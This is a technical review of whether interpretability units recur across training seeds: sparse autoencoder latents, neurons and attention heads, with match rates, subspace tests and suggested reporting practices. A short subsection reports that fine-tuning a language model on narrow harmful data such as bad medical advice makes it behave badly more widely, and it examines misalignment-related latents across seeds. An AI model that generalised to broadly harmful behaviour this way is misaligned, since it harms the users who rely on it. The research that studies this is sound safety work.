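Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) test subspace stability more cleanly than separately trained networks do. Researchers train every SAE on activations from the same layer of one fixed network, so each coordinate means the same thing for every SAE, and the decoders need no alignment before comparison. (Moving an SAE between separately trained networks, as McCann did, does require a rotation.) Transposing the decoder matrix gives one row per latent, and researchers can then apply the same SVD they use for a weight matrix.

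The test still requires SAEs with different initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and its good results probably depend on the shared seed.

### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens but different initial weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs twice, once by the cosine between encoder rows and once by the cosine between decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosines were at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with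 30% for the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

Such matches are too close to be explained by chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others has a cosine of only about 0.15. The measured cosines also fell into two groups, averaging 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they did not.

Seven more seeds brought the total to nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in most runs and others in almost none.

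One of the interpretable latents without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description predicted which texts activated the latent with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10.

### Why match rates range from 1% to 93%

Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents reappear when it is trained again with a different seed. But the share varies so much between SAEs that no single figure is typical.

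In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the sentences in a language model's reasoning into types, and repeated the training with five seeds. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) compared SAEs for a network that designs molecules. The best matches between the SAEs had an average cosine of 0.237, barely above the 0.214 measured for random dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) varied the size of the dictionary on one set of text embeddings from Google's Gemini.

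| Activations | Latents in the SAE | Share matched at a cosine of about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M, one feedforward block | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, one feedforward block | 131,000 | 30% |
| Molecule-design network | 1,024 | 0.97% |

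The rows for Pythia and Llama use the stricter rule that both encoder and decoder must match, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. The three Gemini rows are the best evidence that SAE size has an effect, although the largest of those SAEs also had 64 active latents per text instead of 32.

Peng and colleagues explain this effect by how often features occur. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few true features. Under this assumption, a dictionary with m latents recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Small dictionaries contain mostly common features, which every run finds, while larger ones add rarer features, which can differ between runs.

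Measurements of latent frequency support this explanation. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity between paired latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

A dictionary can also be too large for its data. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 true features. The learned latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but latents from different runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, so the selection differed between runs.

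Dictionary size doesn't always have the same effect, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Size also can't explain the result for the molecule network, whose SAEs had just 1,024 latents. Those SAEs were trained for 50 passes over about 29,000 molecules, or 1.4 million examples, compared with 8 billion for Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training time, so short training may partly explain the result.

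The effect of the sparsity rule is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activation were more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where 0.3% of the latents in a ReLU SAE almost never recurred, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its SAE training was robust to the seed, which set both the initial weights and the data samples. Paulo and Belrose attribute the high overlap in early studies to smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

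Song and colleagues found the opposite order. TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of about 0.80, among the highest of seven designs, and ordinary ReLU SAEs scored lower. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because their average includes every latent and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents with low cosines. They also chose the most consistent settings for each design, so their figures describe what a design can achieve after tuning.

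Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same data exactly with k active latents per example, and within each dictionary, different sets of activations always give different reconstructions. With enough varied data, the dictionaries must then be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. But the number of examples that guarantees this is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents, or about 10³⁶³ for 64 active latents out of 16,384. Real SAEs also leave reconstruction error, so the theorem does not rule out the instability seen in practice.

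The threshold also matters, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have similar effects on a model's output. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, separately removed the contribution of its match in another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

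Li's formula for the difference at the edited layer shows why a cosine of 0.7 is a weak requirement. If c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the latents' activations across the data, and r the ratio of their sizes, the relative squared difference is 1 + r² − 2rcρ. This is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7, the difference is therefore at least 0.51, twice Li's tolerance, even if both latents are active on exactly the same inputs. To predict from decoder directions alone which pairs would pass, Li fitted a rule that required a cosine of at least 0.96.

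### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights.

For each latent in one SAE, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own decoder direction. Several latents may match the same counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents. The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four).

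By these definitions, 52.2% of the latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable, leaving 38% in between. (A comparison of layers in the same paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for this layer and dictionary size.) The unstable share fell at first with longer training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In GPT-2, it also fell with depth, from 21.9% in layer 4 to 3.1% in layer 10.

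The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling and other surface patterns. For example, one unstable latent responded to words that begin with "Tor", while one stable latent responded to "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" was more common for stable latents, appearing in 32.0% of their descriptions compared with 4.1% for unstable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

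Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes by setting latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Based on these frequencies, this removed more unstable activations than stable ones (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, compared with 0.44%). But masking unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance, while masking stable ones reduced it substantially. The pattern was the same when they inserted the masked reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured its next-token prediction.

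An unstable latent therefore does little on its own, but unstable latents have some use as a group. In a later experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues initialized an SAE with latents that recurred often and continued training it. Some latents moved to directions with a lower reappearance probability, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Do the unstable latents share a subspace?

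Gerasimov and colleagues applied the SVD to the decoder directions of unstable latents to find out whether these latents have anything in common across seeds. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable latents each occupy, drawing equal numbers of both so that group size would not affect the result. The effective rank was 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions for the unstable sets, depending on the cut-off for instability, and 80 to 81% for the stable sets.

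Unstable latents thus occupy roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Single latents could easily fail to match between runs in a space this large. If two runs each placed 1,600 latents at random in the same 450 dimensions, the best match for a latent would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

Gerasimov and colleagues then took the leading r singular directions of one run's unstable latents and used the held-out variance capture defined earlier to measure how much of another run's unstable set they captured. They report that these directions captured about as much as r of the second run's own directions, and they take this as evidence that the runs share a subspace.

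Subspaces this large overlap substantially by chance, so this evidence needs a chance baseline. Suppose each run's unstable latents were spread evenly over 460 of the 768 dimensions. At r = 460, runs with the same subspace would score 100% and runs with unrelated subspaces about 60% (460/768), so a score of 70% would be a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues describe no comparison with a random subspace of equal rank.

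The result is still informative without the baseline. Each run's own directions set the ceiling for the score, and an effective rank of 0.6d puts this ceiling above the chance level of r/d. If the score across runs stays close to the ceiling at small r, where chance is low, the subspaces must overlap more than randomly oriented ones would. At r = 77, for example, a random subspace would capture only 10%.

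All the SAEs reconstruct the same GPT-2 activations, so any two groups of latents may favour the same high-variance directions, and the unstable latents may share nothing more than that. A comparison with random subspaces that follow the covariance of the activations would control for this. Another control would be to take r directions from one run's stable latents and measure how much they capture of another run's unstable latents. If they captured as much as r directions from the first run's unstable latents did, there would be no reason to speak of a separate unstable subspace. The paper does not describe either control.

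A classifier provides some evidence that the unstable latents occupy a distinct region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the decoder directions of one run to identify its unstable latents, then applied it to another run, where it did almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were correct with the share of unstable latents it found, reached about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.18 if a tenth of them were. Because logistic regression scores each latent along a single direction, the result shows that unstable latents tend to lean toward a shared direction in different runs, but it doesn't show that they fill the same several hundred dimensions.

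### A synthetic dictionary and a random transformer

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to check that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. Their dictionary has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. These 20 features are the rows of UV, where U is a 20 × 2 matrix and V is a 2 × 32 matrix. Each activation is the sum of eight features from the dictionary. They then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on these activations.

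The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true features almost perfectly. The latents for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, but as a group they had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than a random baseline. This experiment includes the comparison that is missing for GPT-2 and shows that individual latents can be unstable while their subspace partly recurs.

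However, a free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain why so few latents reappear. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles up to 45.6 degrees, so four latents spaced evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. If the latents in each run covered the plane this way, they would all reappear in other runs. The learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or leave much of it uncovered. In hundreds of dimensions, latents from different runs could span the same subspace and still rarely match.

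Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true features in the plane. When exactly one unstable latent was active, they added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's direction. If the SAE has reconstructed all the other features correctly, this sum is the missing true feature. Clustering many such sums brought the latents much closer to the true features, but required knowing how many features the plane contained. Retraining the encoder with the corrected directions held fixed did not improve reconstruction.

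As a control for the stable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared across a wide range of matching thresholds, so it must depend on what GPT-2 learned, not just on the text or the way SAEs train. Automatic descriptions of the random network's latents could still score highly, so a high-scoring description is weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned. The control covers only individual latents. Measuring subspace overlap in the random network would show whether that overlap also depends on what GPT-2 learned.

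Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic model shows how a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The sizes of the stable and unstable groups also depend on the chosen thresholds.

### Pooling latents from several seeds

If some latents recur in nearly every run, researchers can train several SAEs and keep those latents. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and selected the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They then briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, even when it was built from a modest number of source SAEs.

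Its performance on other tests was mixed. The score for finding concepts with a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for automatic descriptions from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests that involve removing latents fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows only that pooling can avoid a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, not that any single training run can.

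A simpler approach keeps every latent. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs with different initial weights, which amounts to joining their dictionaries into one. They compared this ensemble with a single SAE that had as many latents as the eight combined. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between each latent and its best match in any of four repetitions of the whole procedure.

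| Language model | Stability: one large SAE | Stability: eight joined SAEs | Explained variance: one large SAE | Explained variance: eight joined SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (a one-layer model) | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.946 | 0.895 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.987 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.948 | 0.974 |

Part of the gain in stability comes from comparing each latent with those of 32 other SAEs (four repetitions of eight) instead of four. A latent that recurs in 10% of SAEs has a 34% chance of having a match among four and a 97% chance among 32. The joined dictionary includes more of the latents that SAEs can learn, but joining doesn't change the individual latents or make them more reproducible.

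Joining eight SAEs also requires training all eight, and the joined dictionary contains several copies of every common latent, which makes concepts harder to remove. Gadgil and colleagues tried to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender by removing the 20 latents most related to it. On a scale where 1 is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, the joined dictionary scored 0.021 for professors and nurses, and the single large SAE scored 0.047. The joined dictionary probably scored lower because more than 20 of its latents carried information about gender, so some copies remained.

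## What stability implies for interpreting individual units

Paulo and Belrose found a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations that had no close counterpart in a second SAE, but a short description still predicted well when it would be active. A unit's failure to recur is evidence against the claim that training of this kind produces such a unit, because that claim covers other runs, including runs that nobody has carried out. It does not affect a claim about what the unit does in one trained network.

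### The argument from non-recurrence

Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, warn about circuits, the groups of connected units that researchers credit with a particular task. Unless circuits recur across runs, they argue, the circuits may be products of chance and not reliable accounts of how a model works. An argument of this kind against an interpretation could go as follows:

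1. A unit u in run A appears to do X.
2. Run B used the same architecture, data and settings, and performs as well as run A.
3. No unit in run B closely matches u.
4. Therefore, this kind of training does not reliably produce a unit that does X.
5. A unit does X in a network only if the same kind of training reliably produces such a unit.
6. Therefore, u does not do X in run A.

The step from 3 to 4 is reasonable, but one comparison is weak evidence for it. Suppose each new run has a probability p of containing a match for u. Even if p were 0.95, a single new run would lack a match 5% of the time. Four runs without a match are more informative, because they would occur less than 5% of the time if p were above 0.53. The result also depends on the matching rule, because several units in run B may do X together, as in Li and colleagues' example of the face units.

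The conclusion depends on statement 5, which is false. In an earlier example, one network had two units that read inputs 1 and 2 separately, while the units of another read (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Suppose the next layer of each network recovers both inputs exactly. Setting unit 1 of the first network to zero removes input 1 from the output and leaves input 2 intact. Setting either unit of the second network to zero distorts both outputs, so neither unit carries input 1 alone. The lack of such a unit in the second network does not change what unit 1 does in the first.

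The argument does raise a real concern, because unit 1 has no special status in this linear example. The direction halfway between the first network's two units carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2 just as exactly, and removing it has an equally predictable effect. The description of unit 1 is true, but infinitely many other descriptions of the layer are equally good. The units of a nonlinear network may be special, and researchers can test this without a second run by comparing them with random directions in the same layer. If random directions are as easy to describe and removing them has equally predictable effects, there is little reason to single out the units.

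A unit's failure to recur across runs is a more serious objection when the unit is used to support a claim about the world. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on disease data, in which a unit might seem to reveal a biological mechanism. If another run fits the same data equally well without that mechanism, the data are not enough to identify it. Recurrence would not prove that the mechanism is real either, since every run could learn the same misleading pattern.

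Interventions on a single network can support claims about its units without a second training run. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

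### What each combination of results allows

Claims about training do require several runs. How far they can go depends on the stability of both the subspace and the units.

| Subspace | Units | What a researcher may interpret beyond one run |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Matched | The matched units, one at a time |
| Stable | Unmatched | The subspace as a whole, and quantities that rotation leaves unchanged |
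| Unstable | Matched | The matched units, but not the subspace |
| Unstable | Unmatched | Nothing yet |

When both the subspace and the units are stable, one description can cover a unit and its counterparts in other runs. That description still needs testing in more than one run, because units with similar weights can have different effects, as Li found for matched SAE latents.

When only the subspace is stable, researchers can safely make only claims that do not depend on the choice of units. Suppose the two networks in the example above receive the input (3, 4, 12). The first network's units output 3 and 4, and the second network's output 4.95 and −0.71. Both responses have length 5, because the squares of the outputs add up to 25. The angle between the responses to two inputs is also the same in both networks, and so is the effect of deleting the whole plane. A researcher can interpret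 a single direction within the subspace if a criterion other than the units picks it out, such as which direction best separates questions from statements.

Units can match across runs even when the subspace appears unstable. This happens when a few units recur among many that do not, or when the same units recur with different lengths. Suppose run A has units (3, 0) and (0, 1), and run B has (1, 0) and (0, 3). Every unit has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine of 1, but at k = 1 each run's leading direction captures only 10% of the other run's squared weights.

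The last row's entry is "Nothing yet" because a low subspace score has several possible causes. The hidden layers may not have been aligned, which researchers can check by aligning them and repeating the comparison. The choice of k may also be poor, which they can check by repeating the comparison at a k where there is a clear gap between the kth singular value and the next, and seeing whether the score rises.

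If the score stays low after these checks, the runs may have found different solutions. To test this, researchers can project run B's aligned weights onto run A's subspace and measure how much accuracy B loses. They can then compare that loss with the loss from projecting onto B's own subspace and onto random subspaces of the same size. If B works almost as well with A's subspace as with its own, the two runs differ mainly in weights that have little effect on accuracy. If A's subspace is no better than a random one, B depends on directions that A does not use.

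### Four hard cases

A permuted copy of a network, like the earlier one with 512 shuffled units, moves from the last row of the table to the first once its units are aligned with the original's. This perfect agreement is not evidence about training, because the network was trained only once. Agreement supports a claim about training only to the extent that the runs were independent. For example, agreement among the mislabelled Pythia "weight-seed" models would not show that a unit reappears under a new initialisation.

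Individual units can be arbitrary when a network represents a circular feature, such as the time of day. The network can represent the hour as an angle θ on a 24-hour clock, with one linear unit for cos θ and another for sin θ. The first unit peaks at midnight and the second at 6 a.m. In another run, both units could be rotated by 45 degrees, so that they peak at 3 a.m. and 9 a.m. The first run has a midnight unit, but this kind of training does not reliably produce one. Both runs arrange the hours in a circle in a plane, with the angle between any two hours unchanged from one run to the other. If all hours are equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so the direction of the leading principal component is also arbitrary.

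A loose matching rule would hide this. Suppose the two units are at right angles in each run, the rotation between runs is random, and the rule ignores sign. Every unit then lies within 45 degrees of a unit in the other run, so a cosine threshold of 0.7 would match all of them. A threshold of 0.9 would still match 57% by chance.

A direction with little variance can control an important output. Suppose a layer has units (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), and the next layer multiplies the first two by 1 and the third by 100. Input 3 has ten times as much effect on the output as either of the others. But inputs 1 and 2 account for 99.5% of the layer's squared weights, so a comparison at k = 2 could show near-perfect agreement between runs while missing input 3. Weight decay makes such extremes less likely, but a small signal can still decide between two nearly tied options. Before treating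 a subspace as complete, researchers should delete everything outside it and measure the outputs they care about. Average accuracy may barely change if the deleted direction matters only for rare inputs.

Finally, a subspace can be stable because it covers almost the whole space. A random 700-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures 91% of any run's squared weights on average. If the maximum is 100%, a held-out score of 95% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Even a score of 100% would show only that the runs leave the same 68 directions unused. Those directions may be worth interpreting, but the runs could still have very different sets of units in the other 700 dimensions.

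### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

Some neurons in language models recur across seeds, but few pass a strict test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 models of two sizes, each trained from five random initialisations. For each neuron in one model, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens, then averaged the highest correlation from each of the four models.

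As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons in each layer of the other models with a random matrix (roughly a random rotation) and again took the best correlation. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Comparing against the baseline tests individual neurons rather than the space they span. If two runs shared a subspace but divided it into neurons arbitrarily, the real neurons would match no better than random mixtures.

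| Model | Share of neurons that were universal |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) |
| Pythia-160M | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.2% |

These shares depend heavily on the threshold. A neuron with a baseline of 0.3 would need an average correlation above 0.8, so many neurons with a partial counterpart do not count. However, neurons that recurred in one model tended to recur in the others. For a typical neuron, the best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.05 higher than in the least similar one, and for universal neurons the average gap was 0.11.

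The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as you would expect if they detect something specific. The other neurons' activations, measured before the nonlinear function, were close to Gaussian. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. More than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints, and disabling universal neurons significantly increased the models' loss.

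Coarser structure may recur more widely than individual neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared maps of how a small language model processes different kinds of token, based on measurements of all its attention heads. Across four seeds, the maps had the same overall layout, including a separate "fin" for spacing tokens, but they also differed in some ways the paper does not explain.

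### Attention heads across refits

Bali and colleagues tested whether attention heads recur across training runs. They used 26 kinds of GPT-style model and trained each kind 50 times if it had two, four or eight layers, and five times if it had twelve. Runs of the same kind had the same data and settings but different random seeds. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the seed also changed the data order.

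They compared heads by their attention matrices, which record how strongly each token in a prompt attends to every earlier token and to itself. Tokens mean the same thing in every run, so this comparison needs no alignment. It is also unaffected by invertible maps between a head's query and key matrices, which leave the attention matrix unchanged. The stability of a head was calculated in three steps:

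1. Compute the cosine similarity between its attention matrix and that of each head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts.
2. Keep the highest of these averages.
3. Average the result over all the other runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

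The score of 0.70 is hard to judge because unrelated heads can also have fairly similar attention matrices. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, if one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the cosine between their matrices is 0.68 for a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 for a prompt of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, but part of this drop may occur because unrelated heads also become less similar on longer prompts.

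The dip in stability in the middle layers has a similar problem. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resembled other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer attend similarly, each one will closely match a head in another run, whatever its role. Subtracting the average similarity between unmatched heads would help separate real recurrence from this effect.

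Bali and colleagues also trained matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Heads became more stable in the deeper models and in all models without feedforward layers, while performance barely changed. A low match rate may therefore depend partly on the optimiser, so claims about a kind of training have to include which optimiser was used.

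Bali and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones, although the correlations within layers were small and noisy. This suggests that a head can be important even if it does not recur.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This resembles a stable subspace whose individual units don't match across training runs, but only loosely, because Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA, and a CKA value is not on the same scale as the similarity of two attention matrices. Held-out variance capture would test the subspace's stability directly.

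### Neurons that are clear within one network

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts developed in understandable steps. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

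In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution in two otherwise dissimilar prompts, promoting the token "John" in one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels.

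Some of the disagreement about these claims is over what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, treat most neurons as mixtures and split each neuron's weights into several directions. They tested each direction by writing text to fit its description and checking whether that text activated the neuron more than neutral text did. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

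The method found the same directions when it was restarted from different initial values. This is evidence that the analysis is stable, but the network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it does not show that the same neurons would appear in a retrained network.

The same limit applies to Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B and to Shone and Dunlap's results. They support claims about what neurons do in particular networks but do not test whether new training runs would produce the same neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 4% of neurons in smaller GPT-2 models were universal. The models and criteria differ, but if both figures held for one model, at least 66% of its neurons would have one main meaning without being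 universal.

Networks of the same kind may consistently have mostly legible neurons even if no particular neuron recurs. Cammarata retrained an improved version of the image classifier InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and found that all the networks were broadly legible but their individual neurons changed with size. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

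Cammarata's account also suggests testing whether the same concepts share a neuron in different training runs. Some combinations might recur if concepts share a neuron because one grew out of another, but the combinations should differ between runs if networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Researchers could check by matching neurons across several runs and comparing everything that activates them, including the less obvious offshoots of the main concept.

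### Misalignment features across fine-tuning seeds

Testing recurrence by fine-tuning takes less compute, because it starts from an existing model. Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in other areas. Andy Arditi looked for SAE latents that changed when this happened. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model features, lists the September 2025 release as *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models* on its *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page.

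The original results came from one fine-tuning run per model. In a preliminary follow-up, Arditi fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model with three random seeds each and listed the 200 latents that changed most in each run.

| Model | Latents on all three lists | Of ten misalignment-related latents, number on all three lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 145 of 200 | 10 |
| Qwen | 158 of 200 | 5 |

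For Qwen, nine of the ten misalignment-related latents appeared on at least two lists. Many of the disagreements probably involved latents ranked near the cut-off, since 93 to 100% of the top 100 latents from one seed were in the top 200 of another.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning these models on these data changes many of the same latents each time. It is weaker evidence that the latents are specific to misalignment, because some may change during almost any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless advice with several seeds would be a useful control. All three runs started from one parent model, so the check cannot show whether a newly pretrained Llama would have the same features. Agreement between the runs is less surprising if fine-tuning mostly adjusts units that already exist. Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude from a case study in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,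 Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining.

### What a study of a unit should report

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that are both falsifiable and reproducible. Reproducing a claim about one network means repeating the intervention on the same weights, while reproducing a claim about training means carrying out new runs. A study that interprets a unit should therefore report:

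- Whether the claim concerns one network, other runs of the same training, or the world that the data describe.
- How the researchers chose the unit, and how many others they examined.
- What happened when they disabled or changed the unit, on which inputs, and how this compared with equally active units and random directions.
- What they retrained (the whole network, a fine-tuned copy or only an SAE), and whether the seed set the initial weights, the data order or both.
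- The matching rule, its threshold and the match rate expected by chance.
- The number of runs with and without a match. If a unit has a match in all four of four new runs, the 95% lower limit on its recurrence probability is only 0.47. Raising that limit to 0.95 takes 59 matches in 59 runs. These limits do not apply if the researchers picked the unit because it matched in those same runs.
- For claims about a subspace, the held-out variance capture over a range of k, with the chance level, the ceiling and the alignment method.
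- If only one run exists, as is usual for large language models, a plain statement that the study has not tested recurrence.
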